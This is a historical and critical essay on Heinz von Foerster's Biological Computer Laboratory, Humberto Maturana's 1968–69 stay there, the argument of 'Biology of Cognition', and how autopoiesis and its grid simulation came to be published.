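# Heinz von Foerster, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela: the Biological Computer Laboratory and autopoiesis

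## Maturana at von Foerster's laboratory, 1968–1969

Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002) was a Viennese physicist who directed the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL), a research group in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois at Urbana. Humberto Maturana (1928–2021) was a Chilean neurobiologist who worked there in 1968 and 1969. Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist and Maturana's student, visited the BCL fairly often but, according to Gaian Systems, never worked or studied there. All three belong to the history of cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine".

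Maturana and Varela are best known for the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which holds that a living thing is a network of processes that produces the components needed to maintain that network and its boundary. Von Foerster is best known for second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in what it studies and which he called a "cybernetics of cybernetics" (Prutzer 2017, in *Ouroboros*). A thesis about the brain, the closure of the nervous system, connects the two theories. It holds that every change of activity among neurons leads only to further changes of activity among neurons, so an outside event can trigger a change but cannot specify what the change will be. Maturana already held this thesis when he came to Urbana, before the word autopoiesis existed.

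### The laboratory

Von Foerster reached the United States in 1949 with a small book on memory and almost no scientific reputation. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had read the book. McCulloch chaired the Macy conferences, yearly meetings where Wiener, John von Neumann, Margaret Mead and others were working out what cybernetics was. He invited von Foerster to speak and helped him get a post in Urbana running an electron tube laboratory. The conference group made von Foerster, its newest member, the editor of its proceedings, partly to improve his English. Transistors were making the tube laboratory obsolete, and von Foerster's interests had already moved to the nervous system. He spent a sabbatical studying neurophysiology with McCulloch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and physiology with Arturo Rosenblueth in Mexico, and opened the BCL on 1 January 1958. Most of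 this comes from Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000), which draws on von Foerster's private archive and long interviews with him.

Outside money paid for nearly everything at the laboratory. According to the BCL's own list of sponsors, which Müller reprints, the first contract, "Toward the Realization of Biological Computers", came from the Office of Naval Research and began on the day the laboratory opened. The first Air Force contract, for work on hearing in mammals, followed in May 1959. Hutchinson, in *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*, and the University of Illinois Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster* both say instead that the laboratory started on an Air Force grant. The Air Force later became the main patron, with 15 of the 25 grants and contracts on the list. The other sponsors were the Public Health Service, the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Army, the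 federal Office of Education and two private foundations.

The armed services paid mostly for basic research. Müller writes that the BCL never supplied a product that the military used or thought valuable. In its early years, the BCL built machines that imitated the senses. Paul Weston, a graduate student, built the numa-rete, an array of photocells that could count the objects placed on it, whatever their shape. Its cells worked in parallel, in a network modelled on the idealized neurons that McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had described in 1943.

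The laboratory brought together people from many fields. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and the author of a standard textbook of cybernetics, held a professorship there and was in Urbana throughout Maturana's stay. He left in 1970 according to the University of Illinois Archives and Hutchinson, or in 1972 according to Müller. The philosopher Gotthard Günther worked on many-valued logic. The logician Lars Löfgren and the English cybernetician Gordon Pask came as visiting professors and maintained their ties with the laboratory, and the composer Herbert Brün taught courses with von Foerster. A chart of the laboratory's research in 1969 includes logic, linguistics, automata theory, teaching machines and the tectum of the tiger salamander, the part of the midbrain that receives the fibres from the eye. Maturana, who had spent ten years recording from the retinas of frogs and pigeons,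 would have found work there close to his own.

He may not have talked much with most of them, however, and may have spent the year talking mainly with von Foerster. In 1998 Maturana told Müller that he could not remember anything one would call a BCL meeting. Von Foerster went from group to group and understood them all, but the groups did not always understand one another. Other testimony that Müller found supports this account, as does an analysis of who cited whom in the laboratory's publications.

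The arrangement did not last long after Maturana left. Around 1970 Congress restricted military research money to projects with a direct military use, and the BCL had no such projects. Von Foerster looked for civilian funds, failed to persuade the National Science Foundation, and applied to retire in June 1974. Two years later the laboratory had wound down.

### How the two men met

McCulloch connects them before they knew each other. Maturana left Chile in 1954 to study biology in England and the United States, and at MIT he worked with Jerome Lettvin, McCulloch and Pitts on vision in the frog. Their paper of 1959, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", made him known well outside physiology. It sorted the ganglion cells of the retina, whose fibres form the optic nerve, by the features of a scene that set each kind firing, and it spoke of these cells as detectors. Looking back in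 the introduction to a later book, Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana spelled out what that language took for granted. There was an objective world outside the animal, the animal picked up information about it, and it used the information to compute suitable behaviour. (The introduction is Maturana's alone, and he takes sole responsibility for it.)

Maturana went back to Santiago in 1960, to the Medical School of the University of Chile, and began work on pigeons the next year with Samy Frenk. Müller says only that Maturana and von Foerster had met "at a conference in Europe". This was almost certainly the international physiology congress in Leiden in 1962. Both men have papers in its proceedings. Maturana's, on the pigeon retina, is listed in his bibliography on Enola Gaia's *Humberto Maturana*, and von Foerster's is listed in a record of the BCL's publications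 at the University of Illinois Library. The dates on von Foerster's file of letters with Maturana, in the library's *The Cybernetics Thought Collective*, are also consistent with a meeting that year, since the label gives 1962 and then 1965 to 1973.

Müller dates von Foerster's visit to Maturana's laboratory in Santiago to the mid-1960s. The letters in that file resume then after a gap, which may support his date, but the file's label cannot establish the year of the visit. The visit led to Maturana's invitation to Urbana. Letelier (2022), in *Cybernetics in Chile*, calls the first encounter a matter of chance and the result "a most curious symbiosis" between the director of a lavishly funded American laboratory and a professor in Santiago.

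Maturana accepted von Foerster's invitation in September 1968. In May, students had taken over the University of Chile, and he had joined them. Ordinary teaching and research stopped for months while students and some of the staff argued about what a university was for. He remembered learning to listen during those months, and seeing that language was "a trap", because people who tried to say something new kept finding that they only had words for the old ideas. He had already run into the same difficulty in his own work.

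### Ten months of conversation

The fullest account of the stay is *The Wholeness of the Unity* (1979), a short essay Maturana wrote ten years later as a tribute to von Foerster. It calls for some care as a source, because tributes are generous by nature and the theory Maturana had finished by then may have shaped his memories. He wrote his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* at about the same time, so agreement between the two texts is not independent confirmation.

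Maturana put the stay at about ten months, which, starting in September 1968, would have lasted until the summer of 1969. His account describes long conversations with von Foerster that led to a plan for a joint book, a "Tractatus Biologico-Philosophicus", which they never wrote. The title plays on the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* of Ludwig Wittgenstein, a friend of von Foerster's family in Vienna. According to Hutchinson, Maturana also helped teach a course on heuristics, the study of how people, animals and machines find and solve problems. Von Foerster set up the course at the students' request, and seventy of them joined in autumn 1968. The other teachers included a political economist, a mathematician and John Lilly, the biologist known for his work on dolphins.

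In the essay, Maturana says firmly that he already considered the nervous system closed when he arrived. There is evidence for this from the time, because in 1968 he, Gabriela Uribe and Frenk published the study of colour vision that had led him to this view. They had failed to match the activity of the retina to the colours of the outside world, but had succeeded in matching it to the colours that a person reports seeing. Maturana concluded that physiologists had to treat the activity of the nervous system as determined by the nervous system itself and only triggered by the outside world.

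### What is a stimulus?

One of von Foerster's questions stayed with Maturana: "What is a stimulus for the operation of the nervous system?" The words "for the operation of" restrict the question to what counts as a stimulus within the working of the system, where there is no outside observer. A physiologist would normally answer with a list that includes light, sound, pressure and certain chemicals, but these are stimuli from the viewpoint of someone who can see both the animal and its surroundings.

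Taken that way, the question can be worked through with what Maturana already believed. A neuron changes its activity when the cells that act on it change theirs. In the retina, at the edge of the system, a receptor cell changes when light falls on it, but the cells next to it respond to the change in the receptor, not to the light. Nothing in their response marks the change as one that began outside. The effects of that change depend on how the network is built and what it was already doing, so the same flash can have quite different effects at different moments. Tracing the activity further through the network leads only to more activity of the same kind. There is therefore no such thing as a stimulus in the working of the nervous system. The word "stimulus" names a relation between an event outside the animal and a change inside it, which only an observer who can see both can draw.

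This is also why Maturana said that the nervous system in its operation cannot tell perception from hallucination. People still tell the two apart, often quickly, by touching the thing or asking somebody else. In Maturana's terms, they do so through further operations, comparing one experience with another, and the nervous system never compares its activity with the world as it is.

He briefly mentions experiments that show the difference. In the early 1940s the American biologist Leon Stone rotated the eyes of salamanders. After such an operation the eye heals and the animal sees again, but when food appears in front of it, it lunges the wrong way, and keeps doing so. An observer will say that the salamander is mistaken about where the food is. The mistake is real, and the animal may starve because of it, but it exists only from a viewpoint that includes both the salamander and the food.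 Inside the animal, a given pattern of activity on the retina still leads to the same movement as before the operation, so nothing has gone wrong there.

The question led Maturana towards a general rule that how a system works should be kept apart from an observer's description of the whole. In the introduction of 1980, he illustrates it with a system in which component A acts on B, B then acts on C, and this lowers the production of D. Someone who sees the whole chain may fairly, and often usefully, say that A controls the production of D, but A acts only on B. Maturana held that control, regulation and function belong to the observer's description of a part by reference to the whole, and are not additional interactions among the components. The same applies to the stimulus.

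The argument does not show that the nervous system is cut off from the world. Frogs do catch flies, and the cells that Maturana recorded in 1959 did fire when small dark things moved across the frog's field of view. A physiologist can accept every step of the argument and still call such a cell a "detector", because its firing does correlate with the moving object, and that correlation explains why the frog gets fed. Maturana replied by asking how an organism comes to have a structure that lets it operate adequately where it lives, instead of how it obtains information about its environment. That seems the better question for the salamander, whose trouble lies in how the surgeon left it connected. It is less clear that the older way of talking loses anything when applied to the healthy frog, as long as whoever uses it remembers that the description is the observer's.

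### Chicago, March 1969

Von Foerster had also asked Maturana to speak at a symposium that the Wenner-Gren Foundation for Anthropological Research was sponsoring in Chicago in March 1969. The foundation had paid for a BCL project on cybernetics in anthropology in 1965 and 1966, and von Foerster served for a time as the foundation's president. Maturana remembered the subject of the symposium as the anthropology of cognition, while Müller gives it as cognitive studies and artificial intelligence research. Maturana was to report on the state of the art in the neurophysiology of cognition.

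Maturana decided to leave out circuits, impulses and synapses, which were most of what an audience would expect from a talk on the topic, and to ask what has to take place in an organism when it knows something. Preparing the talk brought together his research on perception and his teaching in Santiago, which he had thought were pulling him in different directions. His medical students there kept asking what living things had possessed since their origin and kept through every generation. He had tried listing features such as growth, reproduction and heredity, but noticed that he could not tell when a list was complete unless he already knew what a living thing was. By his own account, he first described living systems in 1969 as unities defined by the circular production of their components. He now concluded that knowing and living were the same process in all organisms, with or without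 a nervous system.

Von Foerster also spoke at the symposium. His "Thoughts and Notes on Cognition" directly follows Maturana's "Neurophysiology of Cognition" in *Cognition: A Multiple View*, the volume that Paul Garvin edited from the symposium in 1970. Müller thinks that each paper reads as a direct response to the other, and finds the same two themes in both, closure and the observer. He adds that neither man's concepts derive from the other's. Maturana later expanded his talk into a much longer essay, "Biology of Cognition", which the BCL issued as a report.

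## The argument of "Biology of Cognition"

Later writers sometimes mistake "Biology of Cognition" for the symposium paper it grew out of, "Neurophysiology of Cognition". The paper is 21 pages long in Garvin's volume, while the essay is 54 pages long in the 1980 reprint. The essay is the BCL's Report 9.0, dated 1 November 1970. Köck (2015), who helped translate the essay into German in 1974, lists the two separately in *Neurosophie*.

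*Biology of Cognition* is hard to read. Maturana (1970) declines to define "cognition", "life" or "interaction", and asks readers to infer the meanings from how he uses the words and to judge each part by the whole. In his introduction to his 1980 book with Varela, he added that he had refused any concession to notions he thought misleading, even if this made the text obscure. The argument still has an order, and most of it can be put in plainer words.

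### From the observer to the cell

Maturana begins with what he sees as a basic assumption of science, that objective knowledge describes the thing known. This leaves open what knowing is. Biologists leave the same question open when they say that sense organs gather information and the nervous system codes it, without explaining what gathering and coding are inside an animal. He therefore asks what cognition is in a living thing, both as a function and as a process.

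Maturana begins with the statement "Anything said is said by an observer." The observer is a human being and so a living system, so a theory of knowledge must also cover the person who proposes it. An observer can see an organism and its surroundings together, but the organism has only its niche, the kinds of interaction it can enter into. This niche overlaps only partly with what the observer calls the organism's environment.

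Maturana then turns to what makes something alive. A cell gets energy by breaking down chemicals and uses it to build large molecules such as proteins. Some of those proteins are enzymes without which the breakdown would stop, so each process needs what the other makes. He calls this a circular organization, in which the parts maintain the organization that produces them. Evolution changes how a lineage maintains this organization, but any organism that loses it dies.

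A circle like this can continue only if the conditions it needs keep recurring. Maturana says that the organization of a living system implies a prediction that an interaction that happened once will happen again. A cell equipped to digest a certain sugar "predicts" sugar of that kind, though not any particular molecule of it, and the cell falls apart if the sugar never comes. "Prediction" here is best read as an observer's description of the conditions that a cell with that makeup needs.

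The essay's best-known claim is that "living as a process is a process of cognition". Maturana defines a cognitive system as one that can act in ways that matter to its own maintenance, within the range of interactions its organization allows, and all living systems do this. He reaches the claim on the ninth page, before any neurophysiology, and it depends on his chosen definition of "cognition". Mingers (1991), in *The Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela*, explains the theory sympathetically but would still keep the word in its ordinary sense. There is good reason to agree with him, because if bacteria already have cognition, another word is needed for what cats can do and bacteria cannot.

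### The closed network

Maturana argues that a nervous system lets an animal respond to relations. When a cat sees a bird, light changes single receptors in the cat's eyes, much as light sets off a chemical step in a leaf, but the cat's behaviour changes in response to the pattern among many receptors at once. Some animals can also respond to patterns in their own nervous activity, which is what Maturana means by thinking.

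Maturana had brought the thesis of closure with him to Urbana. He argues that it holds even for muscles, which seem to be an exception because they act on the world. He reasons that every movement changes the activity of the receptors, so the loop closes through the outside. He cites an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in darkness and let some of them see light only while another cat carried them about. The carried kittens did not learn to guide themselves by sight. Maturana concludes that finding one's way by sight consists of linking movements to the sensory changes they cause.

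Maturana compares the nervous system to a pilot who lands in total darkness by keeping the instrument readings within set limits. When friends congratulate the pilot on a perfect landing, he is puzzled, because all he did was attend to the dials.

In *Biology of Language* (1978), Maturana adds a thought experiment. An observer standing in a synapse, the tiny gap between two neurons, would describe one side as output and the other as input, and would conclude that the network was open. He thinks people make the same mistake because they stand in the gap between an animal's muscles and its senses. The comparison works for the wiring, but it hides a difference. Some events in the outer gap, such as a fly landing or a branch breaking, are not caused by the animal, and an explanation of its behaviour has to mention them.

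Maturana allowed for some of this in 1970. He described the nervous system as closed but "modulated by interactions". He also referred readers to Ashby, his colleague at the BCL, on ultrastable systems, which change how they work until certain variables settle within limits. He wrote that a nervous system could tell activity that began outside from activity that began inside if other events at the time indicated the source. By 1978 he had dropped this exception and held that people can distinguish perception from hallucination only socially.

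### Colour names and wavelengths

Maturana's evidence for closure was the 1968 colour study, which he and Frenk had begun when Uribe joined them in 1964. They found the same kinds of retinal ganglion cell that others had found, including cells excited by light from one part of the spectrum and inhibited by light from another. They tried to match the firing of these cells to the colours of things but failed, because the same colour experience went with many different mixtures of light and the shapes in a scene also affected the response.

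Maturana says in Maturana and Varela that, to match the retina to people's colour names instead, he and his colleagues needed a way to describe the activity of the ganglion cells without mentioning the stimulus. They also had to treat a person's report of a colour as standing for the state of the whole nervous system. He says this approach let them generate the whole range of colours that an observer sees.

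Mingers describes the work as a study of pigeons, but its title is "A Biological Theory of Relativistic Colour Coding in the Primate Retina". Either way, the colour names must have come from people. The work therefore matched a theory of what retinas do with the names people give colours, which is less direct than recording from the eye of someone naming colours.

An example with invented numbers shows why names were the better choice. Light is divided into long, middle and short waves, and a piece of coloured paper lies on a grey card that reflects half of each. Daylight supplies 100 units of each kind, while a reddish lamp supplies 300 units of long waves, 100 of middle and 50 of short.

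| Paper and light | Light from the paper (long, middle, short) | Light from the card | Paper divided by card | Colour name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green paper, daylight | 20, 60, 20 | 50, 50, 50 | 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | green |
| Green paper, reddish lamp | 60, 60, 10 | 150, 50, 25 | 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | green |
| Yellow paper, daylight | 60, 60, 10 | 50, 50, 50 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 | yellow |

In the first two rows, the green paper sends quite different light to the eye but keeps the same name. In the last two rows, it sends exactly the same light, but the names differ. The light from the paper alone therefore doesn't determine the name, but the ratio between the paper and its surroundings does. Real vision is less exact, but Zeki, Javier and Mylonas, neurobiologists at University College London, also describe the brain as taking such ratios. They tested twenty people with a display, devised by the inventor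 Edwin Land, in which patches of different colours all reflect the same mixture of light.

The ratios in this example stay the same because the paper does. Land (1977), in *The Retinex Theory of Color Vision*, described colour as independent of the amount of light reaching the eye "but correlated with the reflectance of objects", meaning the share of each kind of light that a surface sends back. Colour names therefore depend partly on something outside the observer, at least in ordinary scenes. Maturana was right that wavelengths do not dictate colours and that the structure of the visual system determines which relations count. But the mismatch between colours and wavelengths is not enough to establish his further claim that perception specifies a reality rather than grasping one.

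### Language without messages

Maturana treats language as he treats perception. He distinguishes two ways one animal can affect another's behaviour. In a fight or a courtship, each animal's next move depends on the other's last one. In communication, one animal orients the other towards something in the second animal's own niche, and what the second then does depends on its own state. In his view, words work in this second way, and nothing passes from speaker to listener.

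One of his arguments for this is about evolution. Suppose language had begun as a set of symbols for passing on information. The first speakers would already have needed the ability to let a sound stand for a thing, and this is the very ability whose origin a biologist has to explain. Orienting behaviour needs no such head start, and other animals already have it. (He cites John Lilly's work on dolphins here, a trace of the company he kept in Urbana.)

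Maturana also criticizes the word "information". He imagines two groups of thirteen workers, each building a house. The first group has a leader with a full set of plans. In the second group, every worker has a copy of the same book, which contains no plans and no words such as "house" or "window", only instructions about what to do depending on which workers are nearby. Both groups end up with a house, but only the first had a description of one. Maturana says that genes and nervous systems are like the second group's books. They code a process, and the observer who sees the result supplies the description.

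The building story is a good argument against looking for a small picture of the animal in its genes. The claim that language does not transmit information is harder to accept as it stands, since people do learn from others that a bridge is down. In 1978 Maturana himself granted that the engineer's model of sender and receiver fits once two speakers have developed a common usage. He considered that case trivial because he thought the only interesting question was how they had developed it.

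Language also brings the essay back to its starting point, the observer. An organism that can orient others, and then orient itself towards its own descriptions, is an observer, so Maturana can now claim to have derived the observer from his theory. He writes that this "proves the validity of this analysis". It does show that the theory can include its own author, which many theories of knowledge cannot do, but a mistaken theory could also include him.

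### Can physiology support the conclusion?

Maturana's conclusions extend well beyond the retina. He argues that people can say nothing about what is independent of them. In his view, reality as a universe of independent things is "a fiction of the purely descriptive domain", there is no object of knowledge, and to know is to be able to act adequately, alone or with others. He grants that interactions need a "substratum" in which to take place, but holds that nobody can describe it. Following Wittgenstein, he recommends silence about it. He denies that this is solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists.

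Maturana's argument has an obvious problem, because his evidence consists of facts about cats, lamps and nerve cells. If scientists can know how such things really are, his conclusion is false, and if they cannot, it is unclear how facts about nerve cells could reveal the limits of knowledge. He even writes in passing that what affects a nervous system depends partly on "the properties of the universe", which sounds like a remark about the substratum.

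Maturana had the beginnings of a reply in 1970, when he said that he spoke as an observer and that "the observer explains the observer". He develops it in the 1978 essay, arguing that scientific statements are statements by observers, valid for anyone who can carry out the same operations. On his account, an observer who explains something proposes a mechanism that would produce it, and another observer accepts or rejects the proposal. He invites the reader to join him as a "superobserver" who looks at people and their world from outside. He then withdraws the device, arguing that nobody can occupy such a position and that the argument used only relations open to ordinary observers. Much later, in an introduction to Maturana and Poerksen (2011), *From Being to Doing*, he answered the charge of circularity by saying that an explanation does not replace what it explains. An explanation of how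 observers could arise therefore does not replace the observer who gives it.

This reply clears Maturana of contradicting himself. A physiologist can describe retinas as observers find them, without claiming anything about retinas in themselves, and can use the result to explain how observing works. But the statement that knowledge never reaches an independent reality must then also belong to the observers' domain. It cannot be the result of comparing knowledge with the world and finding a gap. A realist may accept every experiment and still think that observers agree about retinas because there are retinas. Maturana can say little to such a person, since he holds in his postscript to "Biology of Cognition" that argument cannot convince anyone of a truth not already implicit in their beliefs.

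The experiments support a more modest claim, that an outside event triggers a change in a nervous system but doesn't determine what the change will be. This is true of every mechanism, as Maturana argued in 1978. A coin sets off a vending machine, but the machine's mechanism determines whether a can drops. Yet the same machine reliably sorts coins from washers, so a system can determine its own responses and still track what lies outside it. The pilot's dials are useful because they track conditions outside the plane, and Maturana concedes in his later version of the story that the plane really flies only if its structure matches the medium around it.

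The stronger claim about reality needs a separate argument, which has an older source in philosophy. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a philosopher who admired Maturana, writes in *Distinguishing the Observer* that he had reached the same conclusion without the biology, through Berkeley, Vico, Kant and Piaget. Maturana knew that others had reached it before him but believed he was the first to give it an adequate biological foundation. It would be fairer to say that he gave it a biological setting, in which an old argument about knowledge applies both to the frog and to the person studying it.

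### What was still missing

Maturana did not yet have the word "autopoiesis" in 1970 and used the terms "circular organization" and "self-referring systems". He later held that these phrases already implied the idea, though clumsily. But his account of living systems, which takes up about two pages, has important gaps. He names the main chemical dependencies in a cell but does not trace step by step how its parts are produced. He also says that an organism ends at the boundary its organization defines, without explaining how a cell makes that boundary.

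Maturana's vocabulary was unsettled too. He used "organization" and "structure" almost interchangeably, though he later insisted on the difference between them. He described the living system as a circular one "whose function is to produce and maintain" itself, although he was arguing that function belongs to the observer's description. He also called this circularity causal, a concession to friends that he said he always regretted.

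Circularity alone did not distinguish living things from other systems. Maturana classed them as one kind of circular, self-stabilizing system among others. He applied the idea of a higher-order self-referring system broadly, to bee colonies and, in a brief aside, to nations.

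## Von Foerster, Varela and the publication of autopoiesis

Maturana filled these gaps in Santiago with a former student, Francisco Varela (1946–2001), who had studied biology at the University of Chile and then gone to Harvard, where Maturana still had connections. Enola Gaia's *Francisco J. Varela* dates his doctorate to 1968–1970. His thesis was on insect eyes and their "information processing", a phrase he would later have avoided. Maturana was in Urbana for part of that time, and *Gaian Systems* suggests that the two may well have met there when Varela visited the BCL.

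Varela credited von Foerster with introducing him to cybernetics, in a 1994 preface and again in a 1996 memoir, "The Early Days of Autopoiesis", which Clarke and Hansen later reprinted in *Emergence and Embodiment*. Because the memoir honours von Foerster, it should be read with the same care as Maturana's 1979 tribute. But according to Deysha Poyser, in *Emoción y finalidad en los sistemas vivos*, the memoir is almost unchanged from the 1994 preface, which Varela had written for a new edition of his own book. Poyser's summary suggests that cybernetics gave Varela tools, above all mathematical modelling, for studying the autonomy of living things, meaning their capacity to run by rules of their own.

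Varela returned to Chile on 2 September 1970, two days before Salvador Allende won the presidential election. Benjamín Sáez Rubilar's *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos* quotes a passage from the 1994 preface in which Varela called the election his second and true graduation. He felt as well trained as any scientist in the world, and he had a clear problem to work on.

### A manuscript without a publisher

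By the end of 1971, Maturana and Varela had a long manuscript in English and a new word, autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". Publishers abroad rejected the manuscript, so the University of Chile decided to bring it out in Spanish. Carmen Cienfuegos translated it, and Editorial Universitaria in Santiago published it as *De máquinas y seres vivos* ("On Machines and Living Beings").

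Sources disagree about the year of publication. The English edition of 1980 carries a Chilean copyright date of 1972, and library-style listings often repeat it. The abstract of Maturana's later preface gives 1974, while *Cybernetics in Chile* gives 1973 in one place and 1972 in another. The best date is 1973, because Varela and Maturana used it in an article they published the following year. The 1972 copyright date probably reflects when the text was ready.

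The manuscript had admirers before Maturana and Varela found a publisher. In January 1972, Varela took a copy to Mexico for the social critic Ivan Illich, who told him the next morning that it put "autonomy at the centre of science". Stafford Beer, an English management consultant and cybernetician, was then visiting Chile regularly to design Cybersyn, a communication and control system for the national economy. He liked the manuscript so much that Maturana and Varela asked him to write a preface.

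The book tidied up the vocabulary of "Biology of Cognition". Maturana and Varela now described a living thing as a machine that keeps its own organization constant, much as a thermostat keeps a temperature constant. They used "machine" to mean any system that works through the properties of its parts, whether or not anybody built it. They called a machine that makes something other than itself, such as a car factory, allopoietic. They also dropped the idea that a living system's function is to maintain itself, in keeping with Maturana's view that functions belong to the observer's description.

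Von Foerster mainly helped with a shorter text in English, which Varela and Maturana wrote with Ricardo Uribe. The University of Illinois' *Ricardo B. Uribe Papers, 1948-1997* include a 1972 draft labelled "second writing", whose title includes the phrase "Modeling of a Minimal Case". Poyser writes that von Foerster helped to refine the paper. According to Gaian Systems, he also developed it at the BCL and dealt with the editors of the journal *BioSystems*, which published Varela, Maturana and Uribe's *Autopoiesis* in May 1974. The BCL listed it as number 239 of its own publications.

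The draft shows that the paper was under way well before the military coup of September 1973, after which Varela had to leave Chile. Gaian Systems presents von Foerster's efforts as help for a young scientist in exile, but exile can explain only the last stage of getting the paper published. There is also no reason to think that von Foerster supplied the central idea, which was already in the long manuscript. His help was still important. Varela thought that the international scientific community finally received the idea through this paper, while the book remained in Spanish.

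### The definition and its test

In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, an introduction to the paper, Randall Beer writes that scientists usually define life by listing either its ingredients or its typical features, such as metabolism, growth and evolution. (He is not Stafford Beer, who worked in Chile.) Maturana had given up on such lists in the 1960s. He, Varela and Uribe instead defined life as a kind of organization.

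They define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components. These components must take part in the network that produced them and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. In a cell, enzymes help to make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on working. The second requirement adds an account, missing in 1970, of how a living thing comes to have a boundary.

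Varela and colleagues claimed that any system organized in this way in physical space is alive, and that every living system is organized in this way. They left reproduction out of the definition because a thing must exist as a unit before it can reproduce. A mule therefore counts as alive even though it is sterile. Self-reproducing micelles are a harder case. Chemists have made these tiny clusters of soap-like molecules in the laboratory, and they reproduce without genes. Anyone who thinks genes are essential to life will refuse to call them alive, however well they fit the definition, and the definition gives that person no independent reason to reconsider.

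The paper also offers a test in six steps, which can be put as questions:

1. Does the thing have a boundary that an observer can identify?
2. Does it have components that an observer can describe?
3. Do the properties of the components account for how they interact and change?
4. Do the components of the boundary form it by their own interactions with their neighbours, so that the observer is not simply drawing a line?
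5. Do processes in the system produce those boundary components?
6. Do they also produce all the other components, except for permanent ones that the production needs?

To count as autopoietic, a system has to pass every step. A salt crystal passes the first four, because its surface forms through the attraction between neighbouring ions. It fails the fifth because the ions come ready-made from the solution. A car factory also fails, because it makes cars and other people build its walls.

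### A cell on a grid

To show that such a system could arise from simple parts, Varela and colleagues wrote a computer model. It takes place on a square grid with three kinds of element: substrate (S), which is the raw material, a catalyst (K), and links (L), from which a wall can form. The elements move about at random and take part in three processes:

- **Composition:** K + 2S → K + L. Near the catalyst, two substrate elements become one link. The catalyst stays as it was, and the square left over becomes a hole into which other elements can move.
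- **Bonding:** Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁. A link joins a chain of *n* links, making it one link longer. Each link can bond with at most two others, so a chain may close into a ring.
- **Decay:** L → 2S. A link, free or bonded, falls apart into two substrate elements.

One more property makes the ring useful. Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but the catalyst and free links cannot.

Suppose a ring has formed around the catalyst and one of its links decays, leaving a gap in the wall with a loose end on either side. Substrate has been coming in through the wall, and the catalyst has been turning it into new links, which cannot get out. If one of these drifts into the gap, it bonds with both loose ends and closes the ring. If none arrives in time, the catalyst may drift out through the gap, and the links it makes will scatter over the grid.

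The wall and the production depend on each other, because the wall keeps new links where they are needed and production replaces the links that the wall loses. The program contains no instruction for repair, so "repair" is an observer's word for the outcome, as Maturana would insist.

The comparison with a cell is weakest at the catalyst. Nothing in the model produces the catalyst, and it never decays. It passes the test because the sixth step makes an exception for permanent components, but a cell has to keep replacing its enzymes. The model therefore shows a system producing its own boundary, but not the harder process of producing its own catalyst.

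### A missing rule

More than twenty years later, Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, tried to rebuild the model with newer software. McMullin (1997) compared the published procedure with the published results and found significant discrepancies. With Varela's permission, he also published some of the original documentation and FORTRAN IV code. The code contained an interaction that was missing from all previous descriptions of the model.

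McMullin and Varela (1997) called this interaction "chain-based bond inhibition" and reported that it was essential to the model. It stops free links from bonding with one another when they are close to an existing chain. Without it, the new links inside the ring tend to bond with one another. Bonded links no longer move, so when the wall breaks there are no free links to fill the gap.

Anyone who programmed the model from the 1974 article would therefore have left out an essential rule. The need for this rule undermines the article's implicit claim that composition, bonding and decay are enough to maintain the wall. But the new program, which included the rule, produced and maintained such boundaries, which supports the broader claim that a self-maintaining boundary can arise from local rules. There is no sign that anyone meant to hide the rule, and Varela co-authored the correction. He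 and McMullin used the case to argue that researchers should publish their complete programs.

The extra rule does make the model less impressive, though, because it keeps a supply of spare parts beside the wall, which is what a programmer who wanted the wall to last would arrange. A chemist may reasonably ask which real molecules behave like that.

Von Kamp, one of McMullin's doctoral students, was harsher. In *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* (2002), he concluded that the units in the original model were not autopoietic, but that those in his own extended version, which could also divide, were. He found the theory too ambiguous to be the best starting point for a definition of life and preferred others, including Stuart Kauffman's work on networks of chemicals that speed up one another's production. But he thought autopoiesis captured how a living thing marks itself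 off from everything else, which those theories neglected.

Von Kamp also cites the biologist Howard Pattee's warning that a simulation does not turn into the real thing by becoming more lifelike. Varela and colleagues had reserved "living" for autopoiesis in physical space, so even a perfect run of their model would not have been alive by their definition. The model was meant to show that the idea was coherent and could work, and an incomplete list of rules was a serious fault for that purpose.

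### Von Foerster's other help

By the time the article appeared, von Foerster was also helping Chileans who were in danger. During Allende's government, he and Maturana had taught cybernetics to engineers and administrators working on Cybersyn, though neither helped run it day to day. After the coup on 11 September 1973, according to *Cybernetics in Chile*, he did all he could to protect many people who had been involved in the project. Varela found work in Colorado and stayed there from 1974 to 1978.

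Von Foerster could also offer a route to readers outside science. In 1970 he had reviewed George Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form*, a book on logic, for Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook of the American counterculture. Brand's usual reviewers had been unable to cope with the book. Von Foerster and Brand became friends, and when the BCL's military contracts were running out, Brand's Point Foundation gave von Foerster $10,000 to produce *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a book that grew out of a course he ran with his students in 1973–1974.

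In 1974 Brand started the magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*. According to *Gaian Systems*, Varela came to publish there through Brand's friendship with von Foerster. In 1976 the magazine printed an interview with Varela and his paper "Not One, Not Two", on the relation between mind and body. Varela had given the paper at a conference that also involved von Foerster and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In *Life and mind*, the philosopher Evan Thompson remembers that people in cybernetics then knew Varela for autopoiesis and his mathematics of self-reference, while others knew him for the two pieces in Brand's magazine.

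The BCL made the longer text available in English as Report 9.4, a typescript by Maturana and Varela titled "Autopoietic Systems" and dated 1 September 1975. Gaian Systems describes it as identical to the text that the Dutch publisher Reidel brought out in 1980 in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*. That volume also contains "Biology of Cognition", so both of its main texts were first BCL reports. Commercial publishers had rejected the manuscript in 1971, and for five years the BCL typescript served in place of a published English edition.

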